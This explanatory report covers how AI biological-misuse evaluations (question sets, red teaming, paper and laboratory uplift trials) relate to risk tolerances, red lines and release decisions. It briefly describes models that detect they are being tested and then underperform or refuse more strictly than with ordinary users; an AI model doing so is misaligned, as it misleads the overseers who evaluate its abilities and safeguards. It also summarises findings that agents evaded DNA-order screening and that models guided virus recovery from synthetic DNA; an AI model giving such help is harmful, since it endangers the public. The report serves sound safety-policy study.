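# Risk tolerances and red lines for AI and biological misuse: how test results can be tied to policy

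## What are capability evaluations, risk tolerances and red lines?

A capability evaluation is a test of what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do, or can help a person do. AI developers and governments run such tests in biology to learn whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. A risk tolerance is a stated limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that a decision-maker will accept. A red line is a limit that a decision-maker will not cross, whatever the benefits, though some red lines allow exceptions when specified safeguards are in place. An evaluation produces evidence about a model, which the decision-maker can compare with the tolerance or red line.

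The comparison matters most just before release, when a company has tested a new model and must choose whether to publish it, restrict it or hold it back. Releasing it in any form means accepting some risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), gives the hypothetical example of a release that raises the risk of a malicious actor acquiring a biological weapon by 0.01%. Companies at the time did not appear to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept, and without such limits they could not have explained whether 0.01% was too much.

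Test results seldom make the choice obvious either. In 2025, several major developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by an international group of experts. Applying safeguards for this reason, without proof that a model has reached the threshold, is called precautionary activation.

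### From intent to attack

A biological attack involves several stages, and a model may help with some and not others. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which describes two models and their safety tests, lists five stages: ideation (planning the attack), acquisition (obtaining what it requires), magnification (producing the agent in quantity), formulation (preparing it for use) and release. An earlier edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) maps AI assistance onto a similar sequence, in which language models can help with planning and acquisition, advise on laboratory work and help plan a release, while specialised AI can assist with mass production and formulation.

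Some barriers along this path are informational. The person has to find scattered material, understand it, and work out why a procedure has failed. Others are physical. The person needs a laboratory, equipment, and materials that governments restrict. Tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people usually gain only by working at a bench, falls between the two. Because a language model produces text, it most directly affects the informational barriers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, a brief from an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, cautions that information alone may not overcome the need for a laboratory and dangerous materials.

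The line between information and skill is disputed. Models can already supply some tacit knowledge, such as by troubleshooting an experiment over live video or audio, and AI agents (systems that carry out multistep tasks with software tools) can operate some laboratory equipment. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), a review of the evidence, concludes that AI so far helps mainly with digital tasks and that tacit knowledge and physical execution remain substantial barriers. It also cites an analysis arguing that researchers have overstated the tacit-knowledge barrier. This disagreement affects every limit discussed below, because a model that removes only informational barriers adds less risk if the physical ones remain.

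How much a model adds also depends on who is using it. Thresholds usually treat novices (people with basic technical training) separately from experts (trained specialists or teams that include them). A novice may need help at nearly every step, while an expert already has the foundations and is more likely to gain speed, breadth and troubleshooting support. The Frontier Model Forum found that its members fully agreed only on the importance of measuring help to low-skilled actors, though several companies also set thresholds for experts who might develop something new.

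Chan and colleagues draw distinctions beyond novice and expert. Organised groups can turn information into practical capacity more easily than a lone actor because they can pool skills and equipment. Insiders can get around verification and monitoring. States may gain little in relative terms because they start from a high level, but a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms when a state combines it with specialists and advanced facilities. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it is still debated whether AI mostly makes existing experts more efficient or enables people who could do little before.

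The word "model" covers two kinds of system here. General language models learn mainly from text, and can explain, plan, write code and troubleshoot across many subjects. Biological AI models learn mainly from biological data such as genetic sequences or protein structures. They predict the properties of biological molecules or generate new designs, which someone must then build and test. Language models are therefore the more obvious concern when the user is a novice, and biological models when the user can judge and apply their output. Agents weaken this distinction, because a language model can now operate a specialised biological tool for a user who could not run it alone.

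### Uplift and baselines

Uplift is how much an AI model improves a person's performance over a stated baseline, which is the set of resources the person is assumed to have without the model. Researchers can rarely measure uplift on weapons work itself, because such a study could break national security laws or treaties and its results could be dangerous to publish. They often use harmless proxy tasks instead, such as culturing low-risk bacteria.

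Suppose researchers ask 100 people with no laboratory experience to grow a harmless bacterium. Fifty can use only the internet, and the other fifty can also use an AI model. Ten people succeed with the internet alone and twenty with the model, so the success rates are 20% and 40%. The uplift can be expressed as a ratio of 2 (40% divided by 20%) or as a gain of 20 percentage points. The ratio alone can be misleading. If one person had succeeded with the internet alone and two with the model, the ratio would still be 2, but the gain would be only 2 percentage points and could easily be due to chance.

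Suppose another group of fifty uses the internet and last year's AI model, and eighteen of them succeed. The new model's uplift is still 2 compared with the internet alone, but it is about 1.1 (20 divided by 18) compared with the internet and last year's model. The two figures differ only because the comparison group is different.

Companies disagree about which baseline to measure a model against. Some use the resources available in a fixed year, such as 2021 or 2023, and others use whatever is publicly available now. With a moving baseline, each new model may look like a small step over the previous one while absolute ability climbs to a dangerous level. The Frontier Model Forum describes this problem as a shifting goalpost. A fixed baseline avoids it but can become outdated. If attackers can already get equivalent help elsewhere, withholding one model makes less difference than a comparison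 with the fixed baseline suggests. The Forum leaves the choice between the two open.

### Four kinds of limit

A decision-maker can set a limit in terms of computation, ability, harmful scenarios or risk itself. In the Frontier Model Forum's comparison, choosing among the four mainly means trading off what people can measure against what they care about. This report calls the Forum's "risk threshold" a risk tolerance.

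| Limit | What it specifies | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | An amount of computation used in training | Relatively easy to measure | More computation does not always mean more risk |
| Capability threshold | A level of model ability relevant to a biological threat | Easier to measure than risk, and closer to risk than computation is | Still an indirect measure of harm |
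| Outcome threshold | A threat scenario and the model's possible contribution to it | Connects ability to real-world harm | Realistic and comprehensive scenarios are hard to define and test |
| Risk tolerance | An acceptable likelihood and severity of harm | Addresses risk directly | Estimates are complex and uncertain |

Koessler and colleagues treat training computation as a proxy for capability, and capability as a proxy for risk, though both proxies are imprecise.

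Training computation can indicate capability because models have so far tended to improve as developers used more of it. But better algorithms can produce a capable model with less computation, and a large model may have only harmless abilities. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Koessler and colleagues consider it sensible to use a compute threshold this way, as a first filter that selects models for scrutiny, but not to decide whether a model is acceptable. Participants in an expert survey, the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), disagreed about the general merits of compute thresholds but widely agreed that computation alone should not determine whether a system poses unacceptable risk.

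Capability is closer to risk, but risk also depends on the number of malicious actors, their skill, their willingness to use a model and society's defences. Two models with identical test scores can pose very different risks if one is open to anyone and the other only to a few vetted laboratories. Koessler and colleagues argue that companies have focused on whether a capability could cause large-scale harm and neglected how likely that harm is, which can make a threshold too strict.

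A risk tolerance deals with likelihood directly, but likelihood is hard to estimate. Aviation regulators can set a maximum probability of catastrophic failure because they have records of how aircraft fail. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on thresholds notes that frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems of their time) has no such history, and that it is difficult to model how people and technology interact. GovAI proposes a compromise in which companies would state a risk tolerance, use it to help set capability thresholds, and then base decisions mainly on those thresholds. Using a tolerance to set thresholds requires a risk model that explicitly traces the steps from a model's abilities to attempted misuse, successful misuse and expected harm.

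Capability thresholds have become the most common kind of threshold in company policies. Companies typically ask whether a model gives "significant" or "meaningful" help to someone with limited expertise. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that these words are ambiguous and leave developers to use their judgement. Whoever decides that a given level of help is "significant" is therefore setting a tolerance for added risk, without stating it as a number.

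### How a red line differs from a tolerance

*Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the voluntary guidance on managing AI risk from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines risk tolerance as the readiness of an organisation or other actor to bear risk "in order to achieve its objectives", so the definition takes benefits into account. Koessler and colleagues treat the tolerance more narrowly as a limit, but a company or regulator setting that limit still has to weigh possible harms against benefits, decide how much the cost of safeguards should count, and decide how to handle uncertainty in all of these. The result may be a number, a range or a phrase such as "low risk", and NIST expects it to differ between organisations and change over time.

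A red line applies regardless of a model's benefits. For example, a model might speed up vaccine research but also give substantial help to someone trying to cause a pandemic. Under a risk tolerance, the developer could argue that the medical gains justify a higher limit than usual. If the model's dangerous ability is beyond an absolute red line, the developer cannot use that argument. If the red line is conditional, the developer may proceed only once the specified safeguards work.

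A risk tolerance and a red line can be the same limit. Koessler and colleagues describe a scheme with two limits, in which risk above the upper one is unacceptable under any circumstances, risk between the two is acceptable with specified measures, and risk below the lower one needs no further measures. The upper limit is a red line expressed as a level of risk. A red line can also refer to a capability or an action, so one can be drawn even where nobody can estimate probabilities well. The drawback is that red lines are rigid, so a badly placed one forbids useful work and offers no way to weigh the loss.

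Conditional red lines are easy to confuse with capability thresholds because both may let a dangerous model go ahead with stronger safeguards. If those safeguards turn out to be inadequate, a conditional red line forbids the next step, but a capability threshold does so only if the policy around it includes a commitment to stop. Some policies also set a warning level below the red line, so that work on safeguards starts before a model reaches the red line.

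### From the NIST framework to the Seoul commitments

NIST's 2023 AI guidance includes risk tolerance but does not prescribe a specific one. Where no established rules exist, NIST tells organisations to define a reasonable tolerance themselves. One instruction resembles a red line, saying that if a system presents unacceptable risk, such as catastrophic risk, development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner until risks can be sufficiently managed". NIST is now revising the guidance.

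In October 2023, the UK government advised AI companies, in a paper on emerging safety processes, to set risk thresholds in advance, specify safeguards for each and be prepared to pause if those safeguards were missing. Setting thresholds beforehand makes it harder for a company to respond to an unwelcome result by deciding that the risk is acceptable.

By mid-2024, three developers had published policies of this general kind: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. All three relied on capability thresholds. OpenAI called its thresholds "risk thresholds" but, as Koessler and colleagues point out, defined them by what a model could do, not by the likelihood and severity of harm. METR, a non-profit that researches frontier model safety, compared the policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and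 found that they set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards proved insufficient.

Sixteen companies then made a similar promise together at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024. Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' voluntary *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". Each also agreed to explain how it chose the thresholds, give examples of intolerable situations, and publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in early 2025. "In the extreme", the companies agreed not to develop or deploy a model if safeguards could not keep its risks below the thresholds. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's page for the commitments.

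The promise not to proceed makes this a conditional red line in form. In the UK government's press release for the agreement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), METR's founder, Beth Barnes, welcomed the companies' decision to set out "red lines" beyond which development would be unacceptably dangerous without adequate mitigation. But the companies did not agree on where to draw those lines. Each could define its thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, deployment setting or other factors, provided that someone could assess whether a model had breached them. The commitments also cover only highly capable general-purpose AI, which leaves out narrower biological models.

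Governments went less far. On 22 May, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union issued the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They recognised that a model could pose severe risk if it meaningfully helped non-state actors develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons. They planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify thresholds for severe risk, and hoped to have proposals ready before the summit in France. Computer Weekly reported this as *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines*, although the ministers had only agreed to look for thresholds.

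## What have tests of biological misuse potential found?

To apply the thresholds they promised at Seoul, companies need to be able to tell when a model has reached one. They use four main kinds of test, each closer to real harm than the last. Question sets measure what a model knows. In expert red teaming, specialists play the attacker and see how much help they can get from the model. Paper-based uplift trials compare the written work of people with and without a model, and laboratory trials compare their practical lab work. Language models now outscore specialist virologists on written questions, but in the largest laboratory trial so far, novices with mid-2025 models completed the core tasks no more often than novices who had only the internet.

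### Question sets

A question set is an exam with fixed questions and, usually, automatic marking. Companies can run one cheaply on every new model and compare scores over time. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a 2025 review of eight developers by the research organisation Epoch AI, found that question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

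Three sets of test questions recur in the developers' reports, including *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) and LAB-Bench. WMDP consists of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, and Epoch AI likens it to a science quiz. LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, tests general research skills such as reading figures and working with biological sequences. One part requires the model to find errors deliberately added to published laboratory protocols. Epoch AI doubts that this part reveals much about misuse, since a real attacker could look up the correct protocol.

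The WMDP paper gives three reasons to test models' knowledge, despite the common objection that equipment and materials are what really hold an attacker back. Laboratory automation and outsourcing may loosen these physical constraints, some knowledge helps a person get around them, and knowing about more dangerous threats raises the expected damage even if the constraints stay in place.

The third set, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), comes closer to practical work. SecureBio, a non-profit, built it from 322 questions about why a laboratory procedure has failed and how to fix it. Many questions include images, and the writers tried to choose problems whose answers nobody could find online. In the usual format, each question lists four to ten statements and the test-taker must pick every true one, with no credit for a partly correct answer. Guessing would succeed about once in 16 tries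 with four statements and once in 1,024 with ten.

That strictness helps explain why experts score so low. About three dozen leading virologists, with internet access, averaged 22% on portions of the test in their own specialities. By spring 2026 the latest models scored between 55% and 61%, level with teams of top virologists, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. But scores from different reports are not always comparable. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for instance, counts 279 questions in the full test but leaves out the 172 that need images, so its results cover only 107.

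The VCT excludes explicitly hazardous material, and its questions describe the problem for the model. In a lab, a person has to notice that something has gone wrong and describe it accurately before a model can help. This limits how much a model can help novices, who may not know which details matter.

Some newer tests require finished work. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could write code for a laboratory robot, design DNA pieces that would fit together, and evade the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. Every agent tested beat the median expert on all three computer-based tasks. In three laboratory experiments, a robot running scripts from OpenAI's o4-mini-high assembled DNA with the expected sequences. This is stronger evidence than a correct exam answer, although each task covers only a small part of a project, and running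 the code requires access to a robot.

These scores can rise even when developers are not trying to improve a model's biology skills. In *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 11 older models write instructions for common laboratory techniques and marked them with an automated grader. Models with better general reasoning tended to score higher. The grader seemed to match human experts in preliminary checks, but the researchers want a more rigorous study before anyone relies on it.

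### Saturation and awareness of being tested

A test is saturated when models score so near the top that it no longer separates stronger from weaker ones. If one model scores 96% and its successor 98%, the successor may be only slightly better or capable of far harder work, and the test cannot show which. In early 2023, models mostly scored below expert level on the public biology question sets. By mid-2025, Epoch AI judged most of these sets saturated, including WMDP and LAB-Bench but not the VCT.

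Saturation matters more here than in most fields because low scores are more informative than high ones. A model that fails an easy test of biological knowledge is unlikely to add much risk, but a high score is ambiguous because the questions leave out so much of the real task. As scores have risen, developers have lost the one firm conclusion they could draw from question sets, that a model is unlikely to add much risk. This is a large part of why companies began saying they could not rule out that their models would give dangerous help. Epoch AI thought Anthropic was largely justified in taking precautions with Claude Opus 4 on those grounds.

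*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026; unrelated to LAB-Bench) is a harder test, based on 20 decisions from the records of real drug-discovery and genomics projects. An agent sees only what the laboratory knew at the time and must choose the next step. The researchers grade each choice against 20 to 22 criteria drawn from the laboratory's actual decision. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next experiment, even though one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge.

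In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 tasks that involve interpreting messy raw data from routine experiments. Neither test targets misuse, so neither can replace the VCT in a safety evaluation, but both can still measure skills that the saturated sets miss.

Scores can also mislead if a model detects that it is being tested. It might answer worse than it could, leading the developer to underestimate its abilities, or refuse dangerous requests more strictly than it would with an ordinary user, leading the developer to overestimate its safeguards. Question sets are particularly prone to this problem because a long run of virology exam questions doesn't resemble normal use. A trial with human participants gives the model fewer clues because the questions come from real people working on a real problem.

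Leaked questions distort results in the other direction, because a model that has seen the answers in training will score higher than its ability warrants. In one of the paper trials described below, some participants found LAB-Bench questions posted in full online.

### Expert red teaming

A red team can follow up on a vague answer, rephrase a request the model refused, and judge whether the advice would work. This makes red teaming more realistic than a question set but harder to repeat, because the results depend on who asks the questions and who judges the answers.

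*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) reports that three 2024 models (Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) gave accurate guidance for recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA during extended dialogues. It concludes that models can already guide motivated users towards a biological weapon. According to Hindustan Times, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that major models could reliably write protocols for making viruses and bacteria from genetic fragments.

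These results are strong evidence of what the models can do, but weaker evidence of what users could do with them. Unlike an expert, a novice may not know what to ask or be able to recognise a wrong answer. Without a comparison group, red teaming also cannot show how much a model adds to what a person could find elsewhere.

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a 2024 review of the evidence by Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, describes an early exercise from 2023 in which three groups of three or four students without scientific training used chatbots to plan an attack. The researchers concluded that language models would make pandemic-class agents "widely accessible". The main flaw was that they had not checked how far the students would have got with a search engine.

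In 2024, researchers at RAND, a US policy research organisation, tested whether language models help people plan a biological attack more than the internet alone does. They divided 45 people with varying expertise in biology and language models into groups, and randomly assigned each group either the internet or the internet plus a model. Judges then scored each group's attack plan. The groups with a model did not score significantly higher. Peppin and colleagues treat this as evidence against the alarm of 2023, but 45 people working in groups produce only a small number of plans, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. The study also did not test later models, and the researchers did not rule out that more capable ones would help.

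### Uplift trials on paper

Participants in these trials answer questions, write plans or complete tasks on a computer, so researchers can study sensitive subjects without anyone handling biological material.

OpenAI ran one of the first of these tests in 2024, with 50 people who held biology doctorates and 50 undergraduates. Some had only the internet, and others also had GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 were slightly more accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the same year, Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3, but it did not publish its full methods or say clearly whether the result was statistically significant.

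Later company trials remained hard to interpret. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic ran a trial in which participants planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Epoch AI notes that the internet-only group scored 25% and that Anthropic's threshold for significant additional risk was a fivefold uplift. Reaching that threshold would require a score of 125%, which is impossible if the scale stops at 100%. The scale may have run higher, but Anthropic published neither its range nor the marking scheme. It is reasonable to withhold a marking scheme for attack plans, since it could help an attacker, but withholding the scale's range is much harder to justify.

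The most detailed public trial using computer-based tasks is reported in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, many of them from Scale AI or SecureBio, recruited 57 biology novices for eight sets of tasks. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy answered questions over two months, alternating between working with only the internet and working with models. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, did longer coding and problem-solving tasks, each under only one of these conditions. Participants with model access could use several models at once, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and had up to 13 hours for the most demanding tasks.

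Novices with models did better on seven of the eight sets. On the VCT, they averaged 27.7%, against 5.1% for novices with only the internet and 22.2% for experts. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, a similar set about pathogens of concern to biosecurity specialists, they averaged 41.3%, against 10.4% for internet-only novices and 31.0% for experts. The experts could use the internet but not AI models, and had 15 to 30 minutes per question.

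The headline result, that novices with models were "4.16× more accurate", appears to be an odds ratio, as its 95% interval (2.63 to 6.87) is for one. Adjusted accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, an increase of about 3.4 times, or 12 percentage points. The odds, which compare successes with failures, rose from 5:95 to about 17:83, a ratio of roughly 3.9 before allowing for rounding. Chan and colleagues repeat the 4.16 figure as a ratio of accuracies, which slightly overstates the gain. The uplift is still large and much clearer than anything in the 2024 trials.

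Most of the novices' gain seems to have come from the models, and little from collaboration. On a molecular biology test, the best model working alone scored 49.2%, while novices using models scored 25.3%. Participants often failed to get the best answer from a model, or didn't recognise it when they did. However, novices using models beat the models alone on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad set of very difficult questions.

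In the one set without uplift, participants worked through a long virology design problem. Those with models scored 53.4% and those without scored 58.2%, but the difference was not significant. Zhang and colleagues suspect they saw no uplift because they had given everyone a key scientific paper, which removed the need to search for information. If so, much of a model's benefit to a novice comes from finding the right source. But the researchers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help, so the result is weak evidence for that conclusion.

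In the same study, 89.6% of participants with models gave no indication of difficulty getting past safeguards, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that safeguards barely hindered misuse. But the figure counts people who did not mention a problem, and at least some of the questions avoided openly hazardous material, so many requests may never have tested a safeguard. The figure is better evidence that models help freely with biology that looks legitimate than that they would help with an explicit attack plan.

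### Laboratory trials

Before 2026, public laboratory studies of uplift were rare and either involved no more than ten people or covered short tasks. The first large one came from Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The companies' safety classifiers, which block dangerous exchanges, were switched off. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025.

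Participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. The core tasks, in order, were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick suitable materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

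Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). With so few successes, the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to finish. They designed the trial around success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and a separate panel of experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. At the success rate observed without models, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Its null result is therefore good evidence against a very large effect but poor evidence against a moderate one.

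The researchers also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to AI models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Access may therefore have had no effect or even made success less likely, though the estimated probability of a positive effect is 85.5%. The researchers had not planned this analysis and chose the statistical model after seeing how few people had finished, so the result deserves less weight than the main comparison, but it uses much more of the data.

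People with models also did modestly better on other measures. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of people without models, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Those with models also succeeded about six days sooner and were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* interprets the trial similarly, with some confidence that there was no large effect and signs of modest help.

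Both groups of participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and among those who used models, the belief that the models had helped declined during the study. Four in ten never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Heavier use did not predict success in the cell-growing task, so encouraging people to consult the models more might not have changed much.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a November 2026 SecureBio and RAND analysis by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, gave a more specific explanation after reanalyzing the participants' conversations and notebooks. It examined the DNA assembly task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA before doing any laboratory work. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in the model group as requesting correct materials. Only 12 of them succeeded, which made it look as if a lack of hands-on skill was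 the obstacle.

But many of the 56 had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had used a combination and a method that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, or 41%, about twice the 21% implied by the original count. Models had often given incorrect advice at this stage, so part of the apparent lack of manual skill was a failure of the models at a task that can be done entirely on a computer. The 41% probably overstates how well novices in general would do, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench.

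Rodriguez and colleagues say that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. They expect future trials to find more uplift. That prediction is reasonable, but better advice would help only if novices followed it and could carry out the remaining steps. No laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have reported results by early November 2026, so the best direct evidence on how novices perform in the laboratory is more than a year old.

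Even a new trial of the same design would leave out important stages. Hong and colleagues supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, and they split the process into separate tasks, so participants never had to obtain restricted materials, set up equipment or take one project from beginning to end. Those steps could make a real attempt harder, but a determined attacker might also spend much longer than eight weeks on it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that if a future trial found a much stronger result, a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely.

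### How much does hands-on skill protect?

The gap between results on written tests and results in the laboratory has intensified the dispute over tacit knowledge. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* argues that AI contributes less for now if the hard part of making a weapon is carrying out procedures that depend on feel, judgement and years of practice.

In 2024, Peppin and colleagues found the evidence of danger weak. The controlled studies they reviewed showed no statistically significant gain from using AI over using the internet, and none traced how better information would lead to a completed attack. They also cited estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access to materials. They wanted researchers to study all the steps leading to an attack before policymakers drew strong conclusions.

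Later evidence has weakened their first argument. Zhang and colleagues tested models released after the review and found a large gain on computer-based tasks compared with using the internet. The second argument has held up better, because the only large laboratory trial did not find a clear gain in completed work.

Brent and McKelvey think that safety assessments have relied too heavily on tacit knowledge, which creates a false sense of security. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive, and to scientists' past efforts to document the steps for producing viruses. From these cases they identify elements that make a technical project succeed, and argue that a language model can describe them in words. The explosives case shows that a determined person can learn difficult practical work for a violent purpose. It is weaker evidence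 about biology, because living material can fail in ways that a chemical recipe does not.

In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak of SecureBio argue that some practical skills are easier to learn than others. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and can learn to run a whole protocol in weeks to months, but that learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They think the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills, so inexperience offers little protection. As evidence that beginners can learn these skills, they cite the 7,500 students who enter the iGEM synthetic biology competition each year and amateurs who work in community laboratories.

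Students usually have teachers, though, and a person planning an attack would have to avoid asking one for help. The Active Site trial is a better test of what people can learn alone, and it partly supports each side. More than half of the internet-only group learned to grow human cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because it relies on tacit knowledge. But after eight weeks, fewer than one in 15 people in either group had completed the core sequence. The reanalysis shows that some of those failures came from bad advice about which materials to use, so the low completion rate does not measure only the difficulty of hands-on work.

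Other sceptics give little weight to success at individual tasks. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* argues that weapons programmes also depend on integrating the stages of development and on building an organisation that can sustain the work. A person could master each skill and still fail to combine them. No public trial has tested the ability to combine these skills, and the Active Site design removed the need for it by splitting up the tasks.

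Epoch AI took a position between the two camps. It found that existing tests did not provide strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, mainly because little could be concluded from them either way. It agreed with the sceptics that text-based tests miss physical skills and access to laboratories, which are expensive to equip and hard to acquire unnoticed. But it thought the sceptics probably overstated the importance of physical skill, since virologists do not consider it the main obstacle, and many people already have access to a laboratory.

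Both camps and the tests themselves have focused on how a pathogen is made. SecureBio's Jasper Götting said in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that much less is known about whether models help with the logistics of an attack. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made enough of the nerve agent sarin to attack the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 14 people, but never worked out how to release it as effectively as planned. Better planning might have made the attack far deadlier, even without better laboratory skills.

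## Why do test results not settle policy by themselves?

A test result describes what a model did, or helped people do, under the conditions of the test. To decide on a release, an official also needs to estimate how many people will attempt an attack and how much harm a successful one would do. The official then has to choose how much added risk is acceptable, how sure to be before acting, and what action to take. Capability evaluations provide neither the estimates nor the choices, and the choices depend on values as well as evidence.

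### From a result to a decision

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, express the yearly harm to expect from a type of attack as a product of three terms:

expected harm = *N* × *P* × *H*

Expected annual harm is *N* × *P* × *H*, where *N* is the number of attempts per year, *P* is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and *H* is the average harm from a success. The harm that a model adds is the difference between this product with the model and without it. The calculation also multiplies the AI-enabled harm by an exposure factor to account for how the company releases the model. The factor is 1 when the public can use the model through the developer's servers, lower when only vetted users can, and possibly higher when anyone can download it.

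Capability evaluations mainly inform *P*, and only partly, because each covers just a few of the steps to an attack. For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues gave values for all three terms, although many were their own assumptions. For biology, they gave no values for *N* or *H* and concluded that there was too little evidence to support a numerical limit. Deliberate biological attacks have been rare, and the known cases differ widely in who attacked, what they used and how they released it.

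Even measuring a model's effect on *P* is difficult. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported that experts found credible baselines hard to set because biological data are uncertain, conditions vary from place to place, and much laboratory skill is tacit. The relevant information is also split between organisations. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments hold intelligence on malicious actors and society's vulnerabilities.

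In a hypothetical case, two officials accept the same finding, that a model doubles a novice's chance of completing an attack from 0.1% to 0.2%. The first expects one serious attempt a year and 1,000 deaths if it succeeds, so the added harm is 1 × 0.001 × 1,000, or one expected death a year. The second expects ten attempts a year and 100,000 deaths from each success, so the added harm is 10 × 0.001 × 100,000, or 1,000 expected deaths a year. Further tests of the model would not narrow this thousandfold difference, because it comes from the officials' assumptions about attempts and deaths, which the tests don't measure.

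Now suppose that both officials accept the lower estimate after seeing new intelligence. One approves the release because the model would speed up vaccine research and probably save more than one life a year. The other refuses because one expected death a year here means a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of killing 1,000 people who never agreed to the risk. Both have read the evidence correctly, but they disagree about how to weigh benefits against harms, and about whether a rare disaster is worse than the same number of deaths spread over many years.

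A test result also has no effect on policy until someone decides what should follow from it. According to SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, some developers give independent evaluators access to their models, but nothing requires the developers to act on the findings. The same finding could lead a developer to add filters, give access only to vetted users, delay the release or do nothing.

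### How sure is sure enough?

A developer deciding whether to apply safeguards can make two mistakes. It can leave them off a model that has crossed the capability threshold (a miss), or it can apply them to a model that does not need them, which costs money and hinders legitimate researchers.

Let *p* be the probability, given all the evidence, that the model is over the line. Safeguards are worth applying when

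*p* × cost of a miss > (1 − *p*) × cost of needless safeguards.

If a miss is 20 times as costly as needless safeguards, the condition becomes 20*p* > 1 − *p*. The developer should then apply safeguards whenever *p* is above 1/21, or about 5%. The cut-off depends heavily on the ratio of the two costs:

| Cost of a miss, compared with needless safeguards | Apply safeguards when *p* is above |
|---|---|
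| The same | 50% |
| 5 times as high | 17% |
| 20 times as high | 5% |
| 100 times as high | 1% |

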